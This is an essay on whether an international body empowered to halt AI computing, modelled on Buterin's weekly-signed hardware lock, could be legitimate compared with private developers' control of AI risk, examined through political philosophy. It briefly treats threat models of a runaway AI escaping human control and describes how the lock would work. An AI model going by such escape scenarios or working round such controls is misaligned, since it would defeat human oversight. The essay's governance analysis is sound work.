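# Judging a global AI halt body's legitimacy against private companies' control of AI risk

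## The proposed power to halt AI computing and the argument from the alternative

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Whoever can switch those chips off can stop advanced AI, at least for a while, and some people who fear a catastrophic accident or a loss of human control have proposed giving that power to an international authority. Such a *halt body* would have power over companies and users in every country, but no world electorate exists to vote for it, so critics ask what would give it the right to act. One answer is that the fair test of a halt body is how it compares with the present situation, in which a few *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models, decide how much risk everyone else bears.

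### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has worked out one version of the power in some detail. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, without handing more power to central authorities. Despite this aim, he considers a global off switch in response to an objection from AI safety researchers. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build the defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. His first answer was legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. He would turn to hardware controls only if liability rules proved too weak.

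The hardware scheme is meant to allow a *soft pause*, a cut of about 90 to 99 percent in the world's available AI computing for one to two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but not into consumer devices. Each week the chip would need a digital signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no ties to a military. The hardware would run for another week only if all three signed. Because the signatures do not name any device, a set that unlocks one machine unlocks every machine, so the three bodies could not keep a favoured company or army running while stopping everyone else. Buterin adds an optional check, a cryptographic proof that the signatures have appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it hard for the bodies to give them privately to a favoured recipient.

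Under this design, the world's AI data centres stop unless all three bodies keep renewing their permission to run. Any one body can therefore cause a halt alone, by withholding its signature or by losing its key. The halt would stop AI services as well as the training of new models, so a hospital that relies on an AI service in a data centre would lose that service at the same moment as developers lost the ability to train models. Buterin does not name the three bodies or give them a procedure for deciding.

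His reasons are mostly practical. If a near-superintelligent system starts doing things that risk catastrophe, people will want time, and he thinks one year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. Until that moment the scheme costs developers little. It should also age better than rules that track the price of a training run. SB-1047, a Californian bill of 2024, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and Buterin points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Computing power, by contrast, has mattered in every generation of AI so far. A cut of ten to a hundred times could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast struggle with the humans trying to stop it. (He thinks humans would have a chance in such a struggle: a commenter under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his reply to a well-known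 scenario of AI takeover, summarises him as doubting that a hostile superintelligence could easily kill everyone.)

Buterin also has political reasons. Governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Because the lock opens for everyone or for no one, it leaves little room for exemptions. It also treats rival countries equally, which he prefers to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force limits on China. Finally, having to go online every week for a signature would be a nuisance, which would create pressure against extending the lock to people's laptops.

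Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He also warns that a central authority is often itself the source of the risk, which applies to any halt body. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

One critic called the pause naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it less so than other pauses, because the hardware would enforce the pause and people would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. The difficulty would then be getting governments and chipmakers to agree to install the lock while the danger was still only predicted.

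He returned to the idea in December 2025, when the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reports that Buterin preferred building a "pause button" to slowing AI immediately. The button would again be able to cut computing by 90 to 99 percent. By July 2026 his worry about who would control it was more prominent. *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he was still open to a pause but uneasy about proposals that would concentrate control in a few governments or large companies. He also wanted people to agree in advance on indicators of serious danger, such as a grave economic crisis or a large-scale security threat, which the 2025 design had not included.

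Buterin's most recent essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is about the concentration of power in companies. It argues against a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead of the others, pause among themselves near the point of danger, and release a safe AI just before their rivals catch up. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that the essay's remedies include spreading defensive tools widely and splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across several jurisdictions. A second article, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Neither article lists the hardware pause among his remedies, so the December 2025 exchange is better evidence that he stood by it.

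### What a right to halt would involve

Buterin's reasons all concern the button's usefulness, not whether anyone would have the right to press it. Answering that second question requires a few concepts from political philosophy.

*Legitimacy* is the right to rule. A tax office set up under a fairly elected parliament may have the right to collect a tenth of a shopkeeper's income. A gang that collects the same tenth does not, even if it spends the money on the same roads. *Perceived legitimacy* is the widespread belief that an institution has this right, and an institution can have one without the other. A president who has secretly forged an election result may be widely believed to have the right to rule without having it, while a properly constituted vaccine regulator may have the right even though half the public distrusts it. A halt body would need perceived legitimacy to function, because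 governments that thought it had no right to rule would build chips without the lock. Polls can measure perceived legitimacy, but they cannot settle whether the body actually has that right.

Part of having a right to rule is giving other people *content-independent reasons*, which are reasons to comply with a decision whether or not they think it a good one. A footballer who is certain that the referee has got an offside call wrong still has a reason to stop playing. Likewise, if a halt body were legitimate, a data centre operator who thought the alarm was false would still have a reason to comply. Such reasons matter even when a chip enforces the halt and the operator has no choice, because the chip works only if manufacturers install it, states admit inspectors and nobody builds a parallel supply of unlocked hardware. All of these parties can refuse to cooperate, and some will think the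 whole scheme a mistake.

*Risk imposition* means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on the pedestrians along the route. The complaint against frontier developers is about risk imposition because it concerns a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. A halt body would also impose risks, since a two-year halt exposes people to the chance of losing a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

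*Accountability* has three parts: standards that someone must meet, information that lets others judge whether they have met them, and the power of those others to penalize failure. A restaurant is accountable to its diners through a hygiene code, a published inspection report and the council's power to close the kitchen. Without that power, diners would be informed but the restaurant would not be accountable to them. It also matters to whom someone is accountable, since a company can answer strictly to its shareholders and not at all to the people who live next to its factory.

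### The argument from the alternative

With these terms in hand, the case for judging a halt body by its alternative can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Whether an institution is legitimate depends partly on the alternatives to it.
2. The actual alternative to a halt body is that a few frontier developers set the level of AI risk for the whole world.
3. Those developers have neither the consent of the people at risk nor real accountability to them.
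4. A halt body, even a flawed one, would do better.

So a halt body may be legitimate with weaker credentials than it would otherwise need.

Premise 1 includes the word "partly" because, if only the alternative counted, any junta could acquire the right to rule as long as a neighboring junta was worse. A more careful version treats the alternative as one consideration among several, as Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane do in their standard for global institutions. This version still needs a *comparative baseline*, the state of affairs against which the institution is judged. The baseline could be the world as it is now, the world as it would be at the moment of emergency, or the best arrangement that people could realistically have built instead. A halt body might look good compared with the world as it is now but poor compared with the best realistic arrangement.

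Premise 2 is a factual claim, and a recent statement by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fits it well. He wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage in full, including Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The assurance may well be sincere, but it leaves the company to judge whether AI can be built safely. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting and policy, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement.

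In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why a small lead in AI could turn into dominance. If every developer's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between any two of them stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens. For example, if capability grows in proportion to its own square, a developer starting at *x* reaches *x*/(1 − *xt*) by time *t*. Two developers who start at 1.0 and 1.1 reach 10 and 110 by *t* = 0.9, so a lead of 10 percent becomes a lead of eleven to one. Whether AI capability grows like this is uncertain. If it does, the alternative to a halt body is worse than premise 2 suggests, because control would pass from a handful of companies to one.

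But premise 2 leaves out every option between a halt body and companies acting alone. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that developers disagreed about the September calls for a coordinated slowdown. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, whose plan Buterin attacked, says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Neither requires a standing international authority that controls the world's chips.

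Premise 3 makes separate claims about consent and accountability, and either could be false while the other is true. People might have consented to a risk run by a company that answers to nobody, or never have consented to a risk run by a strictly supervised company. Premise 4 depends largely on what the halt body is supposed to do better. It might be better at preventing catastrophe but no better at answering to the people it affects. Under Buterin's design, one missing signature is enough to cause a halt, so such a body would tend to err more through needless halts than through missed dangers.

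### Three senses of "lowers the bar"

Even if all four premises are true, the claim that the bad alternative "lowers the bar" for a halt body can mean quite different things, and some of these meanings support the halt body more than others.

People who make the argument from the alternative may mean that the same standard has become easier to meet. Passengers should move to a lifeboat when it is safer than the ship. A leaky lifeboat fails that test on a calm day but passes the same test when the ship is on fire. If legitimacy requires, among other things, that an institution improve on what people would otherwise have, reckless developers make that requirement easier for a halt body to satisfy, but not the others. A halt body that lied about its reasons for a shutdown would fail a requirement of honesty however badly the companies behaved.

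Or they may mean that the standard itself drops. After an earthquake, a hospital may let a final-year student set broken bones, which it would forbid in an ordinary week. Similarly, a halt body that gave most poor countries no say might be legitimate because the danger from unchecked developers was so great, although the same defect would disqualify it in calmer times. Anyone who makes this much bolder claim needs to explain which requirements give way, how far, and when they come back into force. The claim also implies, awkwardly, that the worse the companies behave, the less the halt body must offer the people under it to count as legitimate.

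The most modest claim is that the halt body would be justified in acting but would have no right to rule. A passer-by who smashes a car window to save a child from the heat acts rightly, and the owner would be wrong to stop her, but she gains no authority over him. Similarly, a halt body could be justified in withholding its signature when the danger was real. But the operators' reason to stop would then be the danger itself, and an operator who reasonably thought the alarm false would have no further reason to comply. People want an authority precisely for cases where the alarm is disputed. An emergency also could not justify the steps needed years earlier, when states and manufacturers have to fit the locks and accept inspection based on a forecast. For those steps, a halt body would need either a right to rule or the agreement of everyone whose cooperation it requires.

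The main sides in the dispute differ over which step of the argument, if any, they reject. Those who hold that a bad alternative lowers the standard accept the argument and disagree mostly about which of these senses it supports. Those who think the power to halt needs its own authorisation reject the final step, on the grounds that the developers' faults cannot give anyone else a right to command. Those who would leave the decision with developers reject premise 4, because they expect a halt body to make worse mistakes than the companies would. Those who see better options than either a halt body or company control reject premise 2, which treats company control as the only alternative.

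## The view that a bad alternative lowers the standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives the fullest philosophical support for judging a halt body by its alternative, though it is about quite different institutions. Buchanan and Keohane asked when bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council have the right to rule. Their answer starts from what people use judgments of legitimacy for. Almost everyone may agree that some institution should regulate world trade, while each government would design it differently. If every government held out for the design it thought fully just, there would be no institution. People therefore need a moral standard lower than justice that they can agree on even while they disagree about what justice requires.

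Under this reasoning, the alternative matters from the start because having no institution is itself a disadvantage. Governments that refused every imperfect halt body would have to accept whatever the developers decided.

### Three tests they reject

Under the oldest test, an institution is legitimate if states created it by the recognised procedures of international law. Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments are dictatorships with no right to speak for their people, so they cannot pass that right on by signing a treaty. Requiring every state's consent as a practical protection for weak countries against strong ones would give each tyranny a veto, and weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than outside it. A halt body would therefore not become legitimate just because every government signed its treaty, or lose its legitimacy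 just because one dictator refused.

Consent counts for more when it comes from democracies, but even democratic consent is not sufficient. A small democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so it does not join freely in any strong sense. A small country that imports all its AI chips would have just as little choice about accepting Buterin's lock. Voters also lose influence at each step from the ballot box to a parliament, a ministry and an international official. Citizens of undemocratic countries live under the institution's rules too, although no democratic government represents them.

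Global democracy would meet that last worry by giving every person an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane reject it as a requirement because its preconditions do not exist. No world public regularly argues about common affairs, and the world has no equivalent of the free press, civil society and checks on officials that make elections worth having. A federation of existing states would again include the dictatorships. If legitimacy required global democracy, neither a halt body nor the WTO could be legitimate in the foreseeable future. Rejecting the requirement answers the complaint that no world electorate chose the body, but it does not yet give anyone a reason to obey the body.

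### The standard they propose instead

Buchanan and Keohane keep one part of the rejected tests. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. They also add three substantive criteria and requirements about information.

*Minimal moral acceptability* means that an institution must not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the rights to physical security, basic liberty and subsistence, which are the least disputed human rights. A halt that cut off a hospital's AI service might threaten patients' physical security. One such failure in a crisis would not by itself disqualify the body, since the criterion concerns persistent wrongs, but allowing the same failure in every later halt probably would. Buterin's lock could not exempt the hospital's supplier, so the hospital would need a backup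 on hardware without the lock.

*Comparative benefit* means that an institution must do the job that justifies its existence, and must not do it much worse than a feasible alternative would. The alternative must be morally acceptable, and people must be able to switch to it without excessive expense or disruption.

An institution has *institutional integrity* when what it does matches what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food scandal and evidence that the IMF in the 1990s was lenient with borrowers who had rich and powerful patrons. A halt body that promised equal treatment and then quietly kept one army's computers running would fail in the same way. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures guard against this.

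The three criteria are *counting principles*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane avoid a strict checklist because global institutions are new, people disagree about what they should do, and a fixed rule can fail in unusual cases. But strength on one criterion does not always make up for weakness on another. Protecting basic rights might excuse a lack of integrity if the alternatives were even worse, but freeing trade a little would not excuse human rights abuses. By the same reasoning, a halt body that could avert a catastrophe might be legitimate despite faults that would disqualify one that merely slowed a commercial race.

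Their remaining demands are epistemic, meaning they concern what people can find out. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors but not to the people its loans affect, and that kind of accountability can entrench an institution's faults. A legitimate institution must therefore give public reasons for its most consequential decisions and let outsiders challenge both the standards it is held to and the choice of who enforces them. A halt body that reported only to three large governments would not meet these demands, even if its reports were candid.

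### What a worse alternative can do

Comparative benefit supports the argument from the alternative less than one might expect, though it seems to be the criterion that fits the argument best. As Buchanan and Keohane word it, an institution's legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible and acceptable alternative would bring "significantly greater benefits". It does not follow that a worse alternative authorises an institution. The best surgeon for a hundred miles around still needs her patient's consent, even though he cannot complain that she should have left the operation to somebody better. Likewise, if developers would manage AI risk worse than a halt body, that answers one objection to the halt body but not the others.

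A defender can fairly point to another sentence, in which Buchanan and Keohane write that the basic reason to treat an institution's rules as binding is that it brings benefits people could not otherwise get. A bad alternative therefore gives people some reason to support a halt body, but comparative benefit is only part of what Buchanan and Keohane ask for. They are willing to say that an institution has the right to rule, and is not merely beneficial, when it meets the whole standard. Comparative benefit thus supports the claim that bad developers make one requirement easier to satisfy, but not the bolder claim that the requirements themselves relax.

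Keohane (2007), in *Governance and Legitimacy*, a lecture on countries with weak governments, said that we should judge any institution by asking "as compared to what?" He reluctantly judged that even Pakistan's undemocratic government under Pervez Musharraf might be legitimate, because a much more brutal one might well follow it. He judged that Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe was not, because Mugabe himself had earlier run the country far better, which proved that a better government was possible. Nobody has yet run a halt body or a worldwide AI pause, so neither side in the AI dispute has that kind of proof.

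Keohane's most instructive example for a halt body is Iraq. He thought that the Shiite-led government of the day, Saddam Hussein's dictatorship and American occupation were all illegitimate, and he found it hard to see any government that would be legitimate. When all the alternatives are terrible, then, it is possible that none has the right to rule, and frontier developers and a halt body could both lack that right.

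### The exception for grim alternatives

A later passage in the 2006 paper does support the claim that the standard can drop. Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two of the three substantive criteria and still be legitimate. This might be so if no alternative institution were feasible and accessible, if the outcome without any institution were "sufficiently grim", and if there were reason to believe that the institution had the resources and political will to correct its fault.

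In practice, the exception can excuse only failures of moral acceptability or integrity, because an institution that does its job tolerably well already passes the test of comparative benefit when there is no alternative institution and having none would be grim. Keohane narrowed the exception further in his lecture. He treated moral acceptability and comparative benefit as indispensable, and expected to "lower the bar" only for integrity and for the quality of an institution's information. If he is right, a grim alternative could excuse a halt body that broke its own procedures or published too little, but not one that persistently violated basic rights.

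Whether a halt body could meet the condition about alternatives depends on when people apply the condition. In an emergency, with one halt body in existence and weeks to act, nobody could build a better one. Years earlier, while governments are still negotiating, they could choose a better design instead of a bad one, for example by giving poor countries a vote or letting any two of the three bodies renew the permission to run.

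In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz would count only clearly feasible alternatives, meaning those that some agent could very probably bring about within a given time. This rules out wishful comparisons, but a halt body could not pass the same test today. Founders could also make the condition easier to satisfy later by neglecting every other option. A defender of the exception should refuse it to founders who closed off the alternatives themselves.

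Buchanan and Keohane do not say how grim the alternative must be, or how likely a catastrophe must be for the alternative to count as grim enough. Their example is an institution that protects basic human rights, without which people would predictably suffer. The harm from uncontrolled AI is uncertain, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Company control is also not quite the absence of institutions, since courts, legislatures and regulators already constrain developers to some extent. A defender of the halt body has to show that the outcome would be grim even with those constraints.

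In *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, Maffettone and Ulas (2019) build on Buchanan's later work to address a related question: when can an emergency shorten the process by which people agree on what an institution must do to be legitimate? Their test is more exact, requiring circumstances that are severe, imminent and widely recognised as both. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization issued travel warnings without a mandate and publicly shamed governments that ignored its guidance. States complied, the outbreak was under control by May, and in 2005 they wrote the emergency powers into international health law. Maffettone and Ulas think the extension of power could be legitimate even without that later approval, because everybody could see the danger and the purpose of the measures. They argue that climate change does not yet qualify, because its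 severity is still politically disputed.

AI at the end of 2026 looks more like climate change than like SARS, since even its developers disagree about whether to slow down. A visible near-disaster could quickly change that. But Maffettone and Ulas disregard alarm that an institution deliberately creates to enlarge its own powers. This is a reason for someone other than the halt body to assess the danger.

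The last condition concerns correction. A body that does not exist yet has no record of correcting errors, so the evidence would have to come from its funding and founding rules. Buterin's design does badly here because ending a mistaken halt takes all three signatures, so one body that refused to admit an error could block the other two. A founding treaty could let two bodies override the third after a month. It could also require states to reaffirm the arrangement periodically, which Buchanan and Keohane suggest as one way to keep consent ongoing. In comments published with Keohane's lecture, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf pointed out that if weak capacity is the reason for relaxing a standard, the standard has to rise again as capacity grows, so poor procedures that might be excusable in a halt body's first emergency would not be by its third.

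The exception therefore suits an existing halt body that has a correctable fault and faces a visible emergency much better than it suits the founding of a new one. Maffettone and Ulas likewise argue that procedure should often matter more before an institution exists, since failing to agree at that stage sometimes does little harm. Their reason is weaker for AI, because developers would keep working while governments negotiated. Still, negotiations that last for years leave time for consultation, which an emergency would not.

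The exception covers only the three substantive criteria, so it also does not relax the requirement of democratic consent. Buchanan and Keohane do not require every democracy to consent, though. For example, a democracy waging an unjust war cannot discredit an institution for restraining such wars simply by opposing it. A defender of the halt body might say the same about a country whose companies endanger everyone else. But the defender would first have to show that imposing the risk is unjust, which that country would deny. Even then, the argument could justify disregarding only a few refusals. If most democracies rejected a halt body, the presumption would still count against it, however bad the alternative.

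### Objections to the standard

Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that outsiders can rarely tell whether an institution meets the three criteria, because insiders know more about its workings and may hide what they know. They reply that outsiders can judge openness more easily than performance, and may treat persistent secrecy as a bad sign, as a car buyer would if the dealer refused to let a mechanic inspect the engine. They add that when many independent groups each hold some of the information, officials cannot predict when somebody will combine it, and so have a reason to behave.

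This reply works less well for a halt body. The body's evidence that a model is dangerous might help others build or misuse such a model, so secrecy would not always be a sign of bad faith. Buchanan and Keohane treat transparency as a very strong presumption that good reasons can defeat, which would allow outside experts to inspect the evidence in confidence. Those experts would need to be independent of both the halt body and the developers, and they would be hard to find if most people able to judge the evidence worked for one or the other.

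Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, worries instead that the standard's criteria come with no means of enforcement. An American bank that lends to a poor client must obey laws against predatory lending and discrimination, but nothing comparable binds the World Bank when it lends to a poor country. Choe also objects that counting principles draw no clear line between legitimate and illegitimate institutions, which matters to a data centre operator, who must either comply or not. One can answer that a standard for judging institutions need not include a means of enforcement, any more than a definition of a fair trial has to include a police force, and that founders could write procedures and thresholds into the halt body's treaty. The enforcement objection still applies to Buterin's scheme, where chips enforce the bodies' decisions against data centres but nothing enforces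 any rule against the bodies.

In the conference paper *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) asks who is supposed to receive the comparative benefit. An agency that prevents irregular migration may serve the governments of rich and poor countries alike while harming the migrants. Similarly, a two-year halt would harm a patient waiting for a new drug far more than it would a healthy person. The best reply is that the human rights floor limits what an institution may do to the worst-off, and that everyone would share in the benefit of avoiding a true global catastrophe. This reply is good if the danger is extinction, but weaker for lesser dangers, where the gains and losses from a halt would fall on different people.

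Karlsson Schaffer also accuses Buchanan and Keohane of treating political disagreement as ignorance. Two people who agree about the size of a danger may disagree about how much growth to give up to avoid it, and information from a halt body would not settle that. Buchanan and Keohane do, however, list moral disagreement separately from missing facts, and their remedy is continuing argument that can revise an institution's goals. This suits a trade body, which can amend a rule next year. Under Buterin's design, a halt would take effect within about a week, so people would have to do most of their arguing about how much risk is too much beforehand.

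Karlsson Schaffer argues that the 2006 paper undercuts itself on consent. If pressure and long chains of delegation leave democratic consent with little force, it is unclear why an institution should need that consent at all. Scherz offers a possible answer by treating consent as an indicator of legitimacy, so that an institution may well be illegitimate when few or no democracies approve of it. A refusal can be informative even when an acceptance is not, because a small country that stays out despite heavy pressure to join must object strongly. The further complaint that the paper never ranks its criteria is easier to answer, because Keohane had ranked them in his lecture.

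Scherz's own objection applies especially strongly to a halt body. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that, as they note, generally lack coercive power. Scherz argues that the more power an institution has, the more demanding the standard it must meet. She measures power by the range of matters an institution decides, how important they are to people's lives, whether its rules apply directly or only after states adopt them, and what effects they have. A halt body would decide only one matter, but its decision would affect hospitals, companies and armies everywhere, and would take effect through the chips without a vote in any parliament. On her account, this power would raise the standard, even though the danger was supposed to lower it. The body would fall into her highest class, where comparative benefit is only a precondition and an institution must also protect human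 rights and represent both democratic states and individual citizens.

A defender can reply that Scherz judges institutions by their risks and benefits for people's autonomy, and that an AI catastrophe would destroy far more autonomy than a temporary halt. She also accepts that an institution's purpose can justify relaxing particular requirements, as courts' need for impartiality does. But she regards people's control over rule-makers as part of legitimacy itself, so good results cannot fully replace it. Founders could instead reduce the body's power by having national governments carry out each halt under their own laws. The body would then have to consult the people affected and let them contest its decisions, but would not need to represent them directly. This arrangement would make a halt slower and lose the equal treatment that Buterin wanted from a single lock.

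## The view that power to halt needs its own authorisation

People who reject the final step of the argument from the alternative think the developers' lack of consent and accountability shows, at most, that developers should not set the world's level of AI risk. A body that seeks to command data centres on every continent still has to explain why it should make the decision. On this view, a halt body is like anglers downstream of a factory that dumps waste in the river without a permit. The anglers have a good complaint against the factory, but that does not give them the right to run it or to close every other factory on the river.

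### A good institution and a right over particular people

A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two questions about states that philosophers often answer together. Justifying a kind of state means answering the objections to having it, by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than any feasible alternative without a state. Legitimacy, in Simmons's sense, is a particular state's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. It depends on the history between that state and each of those people, above all on whether they freely consented.

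Simmons compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and good value, and the world may be better for having it, but it has no right to bill someone who never bought a policy. In the same way, a well-run halt body that reduced the risk of catastrophe might deserve everyone's support and still have no right to command an operator who had never accepted its terms. It could also be legitimate for the operators who had agreed to its rules but not for the others.

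Simmons doubts that a bad alternative can even justify an institution, let alone make it legitimate. Thomas Hobbes seemed to think that any state was better than none, and Simmons replies that it is not enough for an institution to be preferable to the current situation or to the worst imaginable one. A halt body would have to be compared with the best arrangement that people could reach without it, not with developers at their most reckless. Scherz similarly worries about using the absence of an institution as the baseline, because that situation may already include human rights violations so severe that almost anything would look good in comparison.

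Few people will accept Simmons's whole standard. He believes that no existing state is legitimate over even a majority of its subjects, because so few of them freely agreed to its rule. A defender of the halt body can fairly say that every democracy fails this test too, so failing it is no special fault. Simmons does allow that some states come closer than others to the ideal of a voluntary association. A worldwide halt body would probably fall further short than most states, since nobody could emigrate from it. Fives, in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, rejects the standard itself, arguing that legitimate authority can rest on several grounds, including distributive justice and voluntary agreement. On that view, a halt body might gain some authority by sharing the burdens of a halt fairly.

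Immanuel Kant's account of the state is a more serious challenge. Kant thought that people living side by side without common laws make one another insecure just by being there, so they have a duty to accept a common authority. Simmons replies that a state can protect its willing members without enrolling everybody. A hermit who respects other people's rights but refuses to join is a minor threat and easy to guard against.

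This reply is convincing for hermits but much weaker for AI. If a single unlocked data centre could produce a system that escaped human control, the willing members could not protect themselves while that centre kept running. Whether one holdout could do this depends on how much computing such a system needs. Even if one could, Kant's argument would show only that people must accept some common authority over dangerous AI, not the particular body that claims the role.

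Simmons's own principles could justify a halt in some cases. He accepts that everyone has a duty not to harm others, and that a person may have to accept an authority if there is no other way to fulfil such a duty. This would apply to a developer that could not make its model safe without outside control, but not to a company that used the same chips to translate documents. Buterin's lock would stop both. Simmons also thinks that anyone may justifiably do certain things, such as restraining a would-be rapist, without having a right to rule. Stopping a runaway AI might be one of them, but this permission would cover stopping the translation company's machines only if the AI could spread to them or if there were no narrower way to stop it.

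### Why knowing better does not make someone the boss

Founders might try to supply the missing authorisation by filling the halt body with people who understand AI. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) calls this kind of reasoning the *expert/boss fallacy* and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he denies that this gives those people *authority*, meaning the moral power to obligate others by commanding them.

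Estlund's reason is that a justification for authority must be acceptable from every *qualified* point of view. The crazy and the vicious do not qualify, but many people who are mistaken do. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine could not justify coercing them. Estlund made the same point about giving economists or college graduates more political power in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. A doubt that a reasonable citizen could have is enough to defeat the justification, even if the doubt is wrong.

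Suppose thirty leading AI researchers ran the halt body and were the best judges of danger in the world. The Indonesian government could still reasonably wonder whether those who had spent their careers warning about AI would see danger too readily, or whether those with shares in a developer would see it too late. It might also doubt that people from a few rich countries would give enough weight to a medicine Indonesians needed. These doubts might all be wrong, but on Estlund's account they would still prevent the researchers from claiming authority on the basis of their knowledge.

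In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best", when true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan's reply has some force when a mistake could be irreversible, since a dangerous model does not become safe because most people think it is. But it assumes that the claim to know best is accurate, which the Indonesian government would be unable to check.

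The philosopher Fabienne Peter gives a different reason for caution in *Political Authority and Expertise*. She argues that many political questions are too complicated for anyone to count as a reliable expert on them. A decision to halt would combine several kinds of question. Engineers can test whether a model can copy itself to another server, but they have no comparable test for how likely it is to cause a catastrophe within a year. Engineering also cannot settle how many delayed medicines people should accept for a given reduction in that chance.

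Estlund still thinks that knowledge matters. A jury's verdict can bind a jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at identifying the guilty. A coin toss would be just as fair, but a jailer would have little reason to respect it. A halt body needs the same kind of authority as a jury, because its hardest case is an operator who correctly believes that the alarm is false. It could try to earn that authority by having researchers present evidence and answer hostile questions as expert witnesses before a panel, which would then decide. The panel would have to be selected in a way that no reasonable government could call rigged.

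Estlund also does not think that authority requires actual consent. He argues that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse an authority, her refusal has no effect, and she is under the authority just as if she had agreed. He calls this *normative consent*. A defender of the halt body could say that any government would be wrong to refuse to help prevent a global catastrophe, so its refusal would not count. But a government can be willing to help without agreeing to obey one particular body, and if it has reasonable doubts about that body, it might do no wrong by staying out.

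Normative consent also creates only obligations. In Estlund's example, someone who owes a friend a favour can be obliged to follow the friend's instructions for cleaning a garage, but the friend may not force her to. If she wrongly refuses to lend her car, nobody may take it. Disabling an operator's chips looks more like taking the car than like giving an instruction. So even if an operator had a duty to shut down when told to, that duty would not by itself show that a halt body may shut the operator down.

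### Whether a lighter standard fits a body with a switch

A halt body would not be a state, but the reasons for holding global institutions to a weaker standard than states may not apply to it. Philosophers usually assume that a legitimate state may coerce people and exclude its rivals, and that its subjects are obliged to obey all its rules. Buchanan and Keohane say in a footnote that this is too strong for global institutions, which "generally do not wield coercive power or claim such strong authority" and need the consent of states for their major actions. A country that loses a case at the WTO, for example, can ignore the ruling and put up with retaliation. Under Buterin's design, a data centre could not ignore a missing signature, and no state would need to agree to the halt when it happened.

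The three bodies could coerce operators without sending police, simply by declining to renew a permission. This differs from a software company declining to renew a licence, because the company's customer could have bought a different program. If every industrial AI chip must contain the lock, the operator has no such choice, and the missing signature disables equipment that the operator owns. Most people would call it coercion if a government remotely stopped every lorry in the country, even if the switch had been fitted at the factory.

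Even so, a halt body with coercive power could still fall under the 2006 standard. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and Buchanan and Keohane include the UN Security Council among the institutions they have in mind, although its sanctions blacklists can harm individuals. But the Security Council relies on states to carry out its sanctions, whereas Buterin's lock would need no one to carry out a halt. Buchanan and Keohane's description would therefore fit a body that asked governments to order halts fairly well, but not one that controlled the chips directly. The second kind of body would not necessarily have to meet Simmons's standard, since Buchanan and Keohane doubt that the strong conception is right even for every state. But its defenders could not assume that the three criteria and the consent of democracies were enough.

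Scherz's graded standards could fill this gap. They would put Buterin's halt body at the highest level, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level of power | Example | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: narrow technical rules that states apply | International Telecommunication Union | Must not violate them | Ongoing consent of democratic states | None required |
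| Medium: broader or more sensitive rules that states apply | World Trade Organization | Must make a credible effort not to undermine them | A way for people to contest decisions | A right to be consulted |
| High: broad or sensitive rules that apply directly | European Union | Must protect them, with means of enforcement | Representation through democratic states | Rights for both individuals and states to take part |

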